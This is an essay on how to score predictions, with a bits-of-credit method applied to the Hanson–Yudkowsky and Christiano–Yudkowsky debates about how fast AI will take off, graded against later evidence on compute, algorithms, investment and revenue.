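Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain much of the difference by overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits their random errors. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny built her theory from the first part and predicted the rest accurately, while Annie had all of it before she proposed hers. A formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well such theories will predict new data:

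score = log P(data, given the best-fitting version of the theory) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, the quantities a theory leaves for the data to fix. Suppose Annie's theory has eight of them and the logarithm of the probability it gives the data is −17. Subtracting k gives a score of −25. Penny's theory has two parameters and fits less well, at −20, but its score is −22, so it is likely to predict new data better than Annie's.

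Someone who can calculate both scores doesn't need the dates. But if we don't know the theories, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit. Readers of the takeoff debate are usually in this position, because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in an essay. Douglas and Magnus make a similar point about science in general. They argue that Akaike's formula suits the step from measurements to a pattern, such as a curve through points on a graph, but helps much less with a broad theory, and that scientists never have the complete information that would make predictions redundant.

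Accommodation also makes it easy to search for successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. If an investigator tests 100 such pairs and none is connected, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Someone who searches a decade of Hanson's or Yudkowsky's blog posts for sentences that came true runs the same risk unless they collect the failures with equal care.

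On Barnes's account, a fact counts as predicted if a person publicly endorsed the theory, giving it a high enough probability to stake some credibility on it, without relying on observations of that fact. How they came up with the theory does not matter. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree, because a stronger endorsement stakes more credibility. A confirmed prediction is evidence for the background beliefs that led the person to endorse the theory. This account suits the takeoff debate fairly well, because when Christiano or Yudkowsky puts a probability on an event, we learn something about his background beliefs, many of which he may never have written down.

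### The reply that only logical fit counts

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that their special value is imaginary. In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds are what strengthen it. A lucky guess is no better supported for having been made before the data were seen. Later critics add that whether evidence fits a theory doesn't depend on facts about the theorist. Predictivism also seems to reward theorists for not looking at some of the available evidence.

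The critics are clearly right to reject the extreme view that a theory gets no support from facts its author used to build it. A teacher who calculates her students' average test score bases her claim about the average entirely on the scores, and the scores prove it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives another reason to reject the extreme view. Suppose a theory has predicted many results, and someone then modifies it to fit one more while keeping the earlier successes. On the extreme view, the modified theory would have no support, because its author designed it to fit all the results, and we would have to prefer the original theory even though it is worse.

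But the teacher already knows that her class has an average. Worrall separates this kind of case from one in which the general theory is in doubt. A physicist who accepts that light is a wave can measure the bands of light and dark that sodium light makes after passing through two slits, and calculate its wavelength from them. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but it does little to show that light is a wave. If the physicist then uses the wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment, a correct prediction supports the wave theory too.

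Forethought's estimates of r, the measure of how much software efficiency improves as research effort grows, are like the sodium measurement. Past research data can show which value of r fits best within the model, but they can't show that the model will still apply once AI does the research. To test that, someone would have to use the estimate to predict the speed of progress under partly automated research, then check the prediction against what happens.

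Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that novelty gives at best a modest advantage, and only in limited circumstances. He accepts that accommodation has real faults, such as overfitting, but thinks that prediction has faults too and that having more accommodated evidence can often outweigh the advantages of prediction. He also denies that surprising success is a good sign of truth when many competing theorists try for a long time, because some will succeed anyway. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, one of them on average will get all ten right. Syrjänen would instead judge the theory itself, for example by how specific its predictions are and how much they cover.

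Dellsén even finds an advantage in accommodation. If scientists collected the data before anyone had the theory, nobody can have faked or adjusted the data to support it. The main worry with takeoff forecasts is a milder problem than fraud. A forecaster who judges whether his own vaguely worded prediction came true has an interest in the answer. By contrast, nobody compiled old economic data to support a side in the takeoff debate.

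Scientists are divided too. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science. About 55% of the natural scientists, and the same share of the philosophers, thought that correctly predicting new phenomena supports a theory more than explaining known ones. Only 36% of the social scientists agreed, while about 43% thought the two count the same. These opinions don't establish which view is right. Schindler's own argument for going by dates is more useful here. It is often hard to tell whether a theorist used a known fact to build a theory, but nobody can have fitted a theory to a fact that was still unknown.

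The critics seem right that a prediction's date does not in itself support a theory. If we could see exactly what each takeoff theory implied and how freely its author could adjust it, we could ignore the dates. But people have stated these theories mostly in essays and blog arguments, so nobody can see this, and the date is valuable as evidence of what the theory implied.

### Measuring credit in bits

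Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much a prediction should count. Let P_A(E) be the probability that theory A gave to an event E beforehand, and P_B(E) the probability that theory B gave it. If E happens, the odds in favour of A over B are multiplied by P_A(E)/P_B(E). Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns this into bits:

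credit to A = log₂(P_A(E) / P_B(E))

Each bit of credit doubles the odds in A's favour, and a negative number is credit to B. If E does not happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities each theory gave to E not happening.

Suppose A gives an event a 90% chance and B gives it 30%. If the event happens, A gains log₂(0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits, over B. A reader who began with even odds should now favour A by three to one, which means 75% confidence if A and B are the only candidates. If the event does not happen, the comparison is between 10% and 70%, so A loses 2.81 bits and the reader should favour B by seven to one.

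| A's probability | B's probability | Credit to A if it happens | Credit to A if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 90% | 30% | 1.58 | −2.81 |
| 99% | 30% | 1.72 | −6.13 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

Raising A's probability from 90% to 99% would add only 0.14 bits to its gain if the event happened, but 3.32 bits to its loss if it didn't. In the last row, neither theory gains anything, however impressive the event may look to outsiders, because both predicted it. If it doesn't happen, both are equally wrong.

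The formula also shows why a flexible theory gains so little. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes and a flexible theory gives each of them 10%. A more definite rival gives 60% to the seventh outcome and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining nine. If the seventh outcome occurs, it fits the flexible theory, but the rival gains log₂(0.6/0.1), or 2.58 bits. If any other outcome occurs, the flexible theory gains 1.17 bits, but only because its rival put 60% on the wrong outcome.

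The theory as a whole gave the seventh outcome only 10%, even though one version of it gave that outcome 100%. Before the experiment there were ten such versions, each tailored to a different outcome, with no reason to prefer any of them, so each deserved a tenth of whatever confidence the theory deserved. *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014) describes a more general argument by Schurz, that if people can make a theory fit every possible outcome of an experiment, no outcome can confirm it. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 100%, so a theory can make some of them more likely only by making others less likely.

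This accounts for much of what predictivists wanted without making the date matter in itself. But it works only if we know what probability the theory gave the fact beforehand. When the fact is already known, someone has to work out what probability the theory would have given it if nobody had known. Colin Howson, a defender of the Bayesian approach, thinks this is the right question, while Worrall thinks it is extremely hard to make sense of. In the takeoff debate, the question also invites hindsight bias. A gradualist who now says his theory always made large language models 80% likely may be sincere, but nobody can check the figure.

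Most of the older predictions have no numbers. Suppose Hanson had called something "likely" and a rival had given it 30%. If "likely" means 60%, he gains 1 bit when it happens and loses 0.81 bits when it does not. If it means 95%, he gains 1.66 bits or loses 3.81. Such a prediction is fairly scored as a range, and sometimes we can say only which side gained. The odds that Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded for the Mathematical Olympiad are valuable because both men gave numbers for the same event.

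Credits from several predictions can be added only if the predictions are independent, meaning that, under each theory, learning one result would not change the probability of the other. Suppose A gives 90% and B gives 30% to each of two events. If the events are independent and both happen, A gains 3.17 bits. If the two always occur together, as when two newspapers report the same test result, A gains only 1.58 bits. Forecasts about AI overlap a good deal, because one better model can raise scores on a dozen tests in the same week.

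The formula also scores whoever stated the probability, which may not be the same as scoring the theory. For example, an economist who expects a slow takeoff might predict next year's chip sales very accurately because she knows the industry. She deserves credit as a forecaster, but her view of takeoff deserves credit only if it helped her reach the figure. A theory that assigned no probability to an event can't be scored on it, and whether the omission should count against the theory is a separate question.

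### A checklist for the recorded predictions

A prediction from the takeoff debate is good evidence for one side's theory if it meets four conditions:

1. The author stated it beforehand, in a text that anyone can date. Without this we can't rule out accommodation.
2. It derives from the theory, so that someone who rejected the theory's hard core would have had less reason to make it. Otherwise the credit belongs to the author's general judgement or to a borrowed assumption.
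3. The rival denied it, or gave it a clearly lower probability. If both sides expected it, it earns about zero bits.
4. It is clear enough to resolve, so that people who disagree about takeoff would agree on whether it came true.

Suppose a gradualist wrote in 2015 that AI would improve steadily. He made this prediction in advance and it follows from his theory, but few people on the fast side would have disagreed about the next few years, and nobody could say exactly what would refute it. Suppose instead he had written that no system released before 2020 would halve the best error rate on a named translation test within a year, because so many teams were already working on translation. If he gave this 90% and a rival on the fast side gave it 50%, the prediction would meet all four conditions. He would gain 0.85 bits relative to his rival if he was right and lose 2.32 if he was wrong.

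## Predictions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008–2013

Yudkowsky thinks later events favored his side of the debate over Hanson's. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong author 1a3orn narrowly disagreed. 1a3orn graded the predictions in a single document, MIRI's roughly 700-page book of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013. Using one document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst remarks. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had since emerged, and mostly claims made more than once, but admitted to skimming some parts and perhaps missing predictions.

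The test was whether the following fifteen years would have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky more than someone who believed Hanson, or the reverse. This is an informal version of the credit formula, because an event is less surprising to whoever gave it the higher probability.

The debate usually includes rival forecasts but very few probabilities, which makes its predictions difficult to score. In 2008, when he and Yudkowsky were discussing some old forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Hanson himself wrote that to score forecasts we want a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things.

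### Hand-coded knowledge and copied brains

Cyc is a huge database of facts about the world, with a program that reasons from them. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his team entered the facts by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko, which modified some of its own rules, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson calls this conclusion reasonable and praises Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought.

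Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc could perhaps only count and check some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of knowledge.

1a3orn judges that Yudkowsky clearly won this item. Today's leading systems don't need Cyc's database, and by 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. He was right that a capable AI would have to know a great deal, but language models learned from ordinary text, without anyone having to encode the knowledge as logic.

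Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before AI, and Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive first. Language models now do a wide range of intellectual work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If "slightly more likely" means that Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of coming first, and Yudkowsky gave it between 80% and 95%, the outcome favors Yudkowsky by about one bit of evidence. 1a3orn likewise called this a small update, because both men were very unsure when either technology would arrive.

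### Sharing between systems and between projects

Whether takeoff is local depends partly on how easily AIs can use what other AIs have learned. Yudkowsky expected sharing to be hard. The AI designs of 2008 had almost nothing in common, and nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple and build on them in what amounted to different languages. He expected sharing to get harder at first as AIs grew more sophisticated, possibly until after takeoff had begun.

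Hanson thought the variety of AI designs was a sign of an immature technology. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, but most technologies settle on what later seems the obvious design. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

The designs did converge, in that most leading systems are neural networks and most of those use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. 1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner, pointing out that engineers reuse one network's internal representations for new tasks and attach language models to systems that process images. They can also average the numerical weights of two related image generators to get a sensible blend.

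Readers disputed this call more than any other. One commenter on the audit had expected it to go to Yudkowsky, because two language models can learn from each other's outputs but have no practical way to exchange what is inside them. Another said developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky's view would suggest and would be very surprising if Hanson were right. Defenders of the audit cited experiments in which researchers averaged language models too, but these models needed a common starting point and similar early training.

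Commenters also mentioned that hobbyists were using text generated by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to train versions of Meta's LLaMA. Large developers have since done the same. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of models by Meta and Alibaba that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. Yudkowsky therefore seems partly right about internal representations. But the dispute was about whether a leader's gains stay local, and for that question it matters more that a competitor can acquire many of a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

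Hanson expected improvements in one AI's design to spread to others. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to another AI written in different code. In 2011 he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general view. 1a3orn thinks Hanson was entirely right, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and text.

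One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, and the objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky was describing an AI that rewrites itself, while the evidence comes from human researchers who publish papers. But he also supported his prediction by pointing to the incompatible designs of 2008, and that support no longer holds. We can't learn from published research whether a company would manage to keep its AI's discoveries secret.

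### Algorithms and computing power

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than additional computing power. He reasoned from evolution that, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, most of the difference in ability must come from how they work. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. He didn't expect a large agency to develop AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he couldn't rule it out. Hanson discussed computing less, but he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures deserved little credit for recent successes.

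1a3orn regards this as Yudkowsky's most important mistake. The deep learning boom is usually dated from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Training it on graphics processors allowed a much larger neural network than would otherwise have been possible. From then until 2020, the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months, which comes to a 65,000-fold increase in eight years.

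Some commenters thought this understated the importance of algorithms. One imagined sending back to 2008 either modern graphics processors or only the paper that introduced the transformer. The commenter argued that researchers given the processors might have invented the modern methods themselves, but that with the paper they would have made a lot of progress on their existing hardware and then bought more, because they would have known how to use it.

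Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later ran experiments to measure how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older one's performance (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They started from other researchers' estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing power used grew about ten-million-fold over a decade. Even if that efficiency estimate is right, computing power accounts for about 62% of the combined growth in computing power and efficiency on a logarithmic scale.

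Gundlach and colleagues then removed individual improvements from a small transformer to measure how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2017 levels of computing power, they estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

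The transformer is a useful improvement on small computers and an enormous one on large computers. If the paper had been sent back to 2008, it would have been much less useful to people with that era's hardware than it was to Google, and the processors would have been less useful to people who had only LSTMs. This result counts against the idea that a small team could make a deep discovery on an ordinary computer and leap ahead. But it depends on extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and it covers only the main stage of training up to 2023.

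Part of Yudkowsky's claim about desktop computers may hold up better. A commenter pointed out that a good language model can run on a laptop once it has been trained. 1a3orn replied that such models were much weaker than the best ones and couldn't keep learning. 1a3orn added that Yudkowsky had meant a human-level mind that learns, running on a machine from 2008. Small models have improved a lot since that exchange. Developing a capable mind has taken vast computing power, but it is less clear how much is needed to run one.

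### Human content, and few insights or many

The remaining items are harder to judge. Hanson thought most human power comes from accumulated culture. He said that if a group of humans with improved brains were isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky replied that humans had overtaken species with a head start of millions of years because humans had the right mental architecture. He expected an AI with a good enough architecture to get by without much of what people have learned, and later cited as support AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without using human games.

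1a3orn weighed this against later systems. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. 1a3orn wrongly says the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, which OpenAI trained by having it play against itself. The much more important example is language models, which developers train on a large share of everything people have written. If these matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point. One commenter would have given him the item outright.

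Since then, developers have begun to rely less on human examples in the later stages of training. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason by rewarding correct answers, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate. R1-Zero still started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human text. Hanson seems to have been right about how AI systems first became broadly capable, and Yudkowsky may have been right about how they improve from there.

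They also disagreed about how many insights it would take to get from the AI of their day to human-level AI. Yudkowsky estimated about ten important ones and thought that one or two might be enough. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. In 2010 he made fun of the alternative by imagining geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, build a city worth trillions and use the money to conquer the world. He argued that cities work because people get many details right, and that minds are similar.

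1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter objected that the transformer is a very simple idea and that GPT-4's main advantage was much more computing power. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy tricks that engineers later find they can do without.

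Gundlach and colleagues give Yudkowsky better evidence than he had in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, in which developers increase a model's training data in step with its size, contributed 3.7. Those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. The gains from small improvements also overlapped. One set would have improved efficiency by a factor of 21.7 if the individual gains had multiplied, but the actual improvement was 7.9.

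The 88% figure is probably too high. Because the estimates were so uncertain, Gundlach and colleagues left out better data selection, which might be worth up to a factor of three, and better ways of splitting text into units, worth a factor of about 1.7. If both applied in full, the share of the two big changes would fall to about 74%. That is still a high concentration, though Hanson's view allowed for some large insights.

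Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and their colleagues at DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. Competitors used both, and neither insight put its discoverers far ahead of them. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was closer on how few insights mattered, and Hanson was closer on whether an insight would give its discoverers a large lead.

### The claim about simple, general architectures

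In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo years after the debate, Yudkowsky claimed credit for another prediction. He said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many areas and would not have thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky remembered countering that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. He thought GPT-3 had a simpler architecture, and generalised more widely, than even he had argued for.

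This would be an impressive prediction, but 1a3orn could not find it. Searches of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up the argument. In the nearest passage, Yudkowsky says that an AI that could do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs. That predicts a broad system, but not necessarily a simple one. His claim that only a few insights were missing doesn't show that the system would be simple either, since a few principles are enough to steer a rocket and rockets are still complicated.

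Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere, or in words that the searches missed. Until someone finds a dated passage, the claim fails the first condition on the checklist, and nobody can check whether he predicted the result or whether hindsight changed how he remembered his position. He should get neither credit nor a penalty for it.

Hanson's side of the disagreement is easier to document. In 2010 he described minds as "vast complex structures full of parts that depend intricately on each other". Someone who took this as a forecast about AI designs would have been surprised by GPT-3, which is mostly one large transformer. Hanson could answer that the intricate parts are in what the network learned. GPT-3 may well count against him, but without probabilities we can't say how much.

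### How well the verdict holds up

1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better than Yudkowsky", but thought a reader could reasonably see anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. The table adds later evidence and shows where each item fits in the theories.

| Item | 1a3orn's call | With later evidence | Place in the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not promising | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky | Mostly a side opinion |
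| AI before emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yudkowsky | Hanson's protective belt |
| Sharing learned content is hard | Hanson | Hanson, mainly through outputs | Close to both hard cores |
| Improvements stay in one project | Hanson | Hanson, for published work | Close to both hard cores |
| Algorithms matter more than computing power | Hanson | Hanson | Yudkowsky's protective belt |
| Human content is unimportant | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | Mixed | Hanson's hard core |
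| A few large insights are enough | Hanson, on one reading | Leans towards Yudkowsky | Close to both hard cores |

Hanson wins three of the first five items, which are the ones 1a3orn found relatively easy to judge. But the two about sharing are not independent, because both depended heavily on whether AI designs would converge. If they count as one prediction, Hanson and Yudkowsky win two each, and Hanson is ahead only if computing power matters more than Cyc. 1a3orn thinks it does, and that seems right, because computing power has shaped the whole field since 2012.

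Yudkowsky's correct doubts about Cyc lend little support to his theory of takeoff, because many researchers who didn't believe in foom also doubted that anyone could build intelligence by typing in facts. Hanson's support for Cyc was more closely tied to his theory, since he wrote that if architecture is overrated, a foom based on better architecture is less plausible. One commenter thought the audit was too lenient on Hanson, arguing that he admired Cyc because he expected each skill to need its own custom engineering, in which case he should have predicted that deep learning would fail.

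The mistake about computing power was in Yudkowsky's protective belt, so he can drop it and still hold that a modest change in design would open up many domains at once. Dropping it weakens his case, however, because it was much of the reason for thinking that a small team could take the lead. The items on sharing threaten his theory more directly, since it requires one project's gains to stay within that project. They are also Hanson's best successes by the checklist. He stated them in advance, Yudkowsky disputed them, and they followed from his belief that no small group gets far ahead of a world that copies its advances. Moving emulation into Hanson's hard core would make his record look worse but would not undo these successes.

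1a3orn drew a lesson about method from these predictions. Hanson had argued that people should rely on ideas that have already produced good predictions, because they can't tell whether an idea really explains the past or has just been fitted to it. His forecasts about convergence came from ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky's forecast about computing came from his own reading of human evolution. The lesson is plausible, but it rests on two or three independent predictions, and Hanson's other favourite idea, emulation, did badly.

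The last condition on the checklist causes the most trouble. A reviewer of the audit distinguished forecasters, who say what will happen, from astrologers, who write things that later readers will probably interpret as correct. The reviewer wrote that if people still argue over how a prediction came out after the evidence is in, it may have been astrology. That criticism is fair to the items on content and insights but a little harsh on the item about computing power, where most readers agreed about the direction of the error. Another reader who went back to the debate thought Yudkowsky did better overall, despite his clear mistake in dismissing very large, simple neural networks.

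### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky made a related claim in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay outside the book. He drew a line marked with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein. The last two were almost next to each other, and the line continued far past them. He argued that all humans have the same brain parts, so Einstein may differ from the village idiot only by some minor "engine tweaks". The essay is about distances between brain designs and gives no dates.

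Readers often took the drawing as a forecast anyway. In an example from *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on LessWrong, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The essay's author had found this convincing until Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected evidence on how long AI had taken to cross the range of human performance. The figures below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on Go, draughts, StarCraft and image classification.

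| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Only the last of these was quick. There are several possible reasons why the other crossings were slow even though human brains are similar. Grace suggested that people share a design but carry different harmful mutations, so their abilities vary widely. AI may also be far better than humans at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average performance stays within the human range for a long time. For example, self-driving cars react very quickly but have trouble with ice or animals on the road.

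The most promising explanation, according to *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, is that humans are enormously far beyond other animals, which leaves room for large differences between people. This has mixed implications for takeoff. AI would need a long time to cross that range at a steady pace. But evolution covered the even larger distance from chimpanzees to humans quite quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists, an idea close to the core of Yudkowsky's theory.

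In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, at least partly out of youthful idealism. This puzzled some LessWrong users, who had thought the drawing was about how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing had refuted that. Others, including one who had worked at MIRI, remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky then confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He said in his defence that this stretch was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

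The drawing alone can't count for much for or against Yudkowsky, because it sets no time limit. His own account of what he expected makes it a failed prediction about time, which supports the gradualist view. If AI spends years in the human range, people can study it, use it and prepare for what comes next, much as Christiano's theory implies. The records from games are weaker evidence about takeoff itself, because human programmers wrote and improved those systems. We can learn from them how fast people can improve a program through the human range, but not how fast an AI could improve itself.

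AI has also improved much faster at mathematics than it did at chess. In late 2024, the best language models could barely reason through a hard problem. By the following summer, two had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since gone well beyond that level. That rise took a year or two, which is far closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the 49 years chess took, but still much slower than the weeks or hours he gave for a foom in 2008.

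## Predictions from the Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange of 2018–2022

In September 2021 Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions they could score. Yudkowsky had said that AI kept surprising people who reasoned as Christiano did, and Christiano replied that nobody can claim such a record without having made different predictions. They argued without agreeing on a bet. A week later they tried again with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and who asked many of the questions. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually recorded odds on one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also made many less precise predictions, and five years of events have tested some of them.

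### What Christiano expected

Christiano's 2018 criterion, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, cannot be tested until takeoff is close. In 2021 he described what he expected to see earlier. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computing hardware research. He expected this spending to be something more like trillions before takeoff, with AI revenue probably in the trillions too. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and he thought it and its peers might grow to 10–20%.

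These figures follow from Christiano's theory that a small team can leap ahead in a field where nobody has spent much, but not in one where competitors have already spent trillions looking for improvements. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before takeoff. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes code, and he guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. He also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before AI caused a catastrophe.

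Christiano imagined measuring how long an AI would need to "foom", or improve itself to superintelligence, without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. If so, an AI that could foom in two years would arrive about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours, because going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. The slower AI would therefore take off first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower one would come first, but doubted that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra suggested that both men thought weak AIs would never foom. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement.

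### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky said several times that he didn't know much about the period before takeoff. He made one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it, as it had with Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected this transition to take years rather than decades, so the prediction hardly distinguishes their views. Yudkowsky expected Codex to improve in jumps and to attract imitators. When Christiano asked what the world might look like in ten years without a superintelligence, Yudkowsky mentioned self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and AI "anime waifus" that would be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic.

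Yudkowsky was more specific about what would suggest that Christiano was right. He would start to be surprised if the effort to build artificial general intelligence ultimately received more investment than a TSMC chip factory. If a single project exceeded $50 billion, he thought an observer should "start to weakly think" that the world looked like the one Christiano described. He estimated that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, so it would earn Christiano 4.3 bits of credit.

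Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of their one bet in February 2022. In the comments, Yudkowsky listed three outcomes that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year on average.
- The world economy doubles in some four-year period before the world ends.
- Somebody spends $10 trillion on training one AI model.

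Christiano accepted only the doubling. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after the world had faced the main danger from AI. The figure of roughly $10 trillion he gave in the September conversation was for the whole effort, including chip manufacturing and data centres. So the absence of a $10 trillion model doesn't mean his prediction failed.

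### Why they found so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. But both men would have started their forecasts for the next few years in the same way, by extending the current trend or asking a good forecaster. Yudkowsky said, for example, that if Christiano predicted three more years of Moore's law, he would predict the same.

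Yudkowsky's confident claims were about what happens after AI crosses some threshold, and by then he expected everyone to be dead. Christiano tried to design a growth bet that Yudkowsky could win in time. Yudkowsky would win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that the world had less than four years of progress left. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

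They also couldn't use revenue, which had been their only general way of judging whether a development was a big deal. Christiano argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulators would keep useful prototypes off the market. A sudden gain in ability might therefore not show up in revenue.

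Yudkowsky expected some trends to break sharply upwards but couldn't say which, so he wanted to bet on a portfolio of them. Cotra suggested using six benchmarks. Suppose they had chosen ten independent trends, with Christiano giving each a 5% chance of breaking upwards and Yudkowsky giving each 15%. If exactly three had broken, the result would have favored Yudkowsky by 3.6 bits. If none had, it would have favored Christiano by 1.6 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for a bet on a single trend that held. But they never agreed on a list, and Yudkowsky said he didn't think he knew numbers.

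Christiano rightly concluded that if two views make the same forecasts about everything people can check, neither has the better track record. This also limits what Christiano can claim, because many of his forecasts about AI's growth were ones Yudkowsky never opposed.

### The economic record so far

Investment has grown much as Christiano expected. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, mostly on data centres for AI, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. If they kept to those plans, they spent over $1 trillion in two years. Not all of this is research spending, but Christiano's estimate for the whole effort included data centres. Investment has risen steeply, but it has not grown tenfold in a single year, which would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

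Revenue is further behind. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized sales of more than $20 billion, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualized sales had passed $30 billion. Even $1 trillion would be about 20 times their combined total, or more than four doublings. Other companies also sell AI, so the gap is somewhat smaller.

World economic growth has not sped up. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3% for the year, a rate at which output doubles in about 21 years. This does not favor either man's view, because Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend and Christiano did not expect it to rise until AI was much more powerful.

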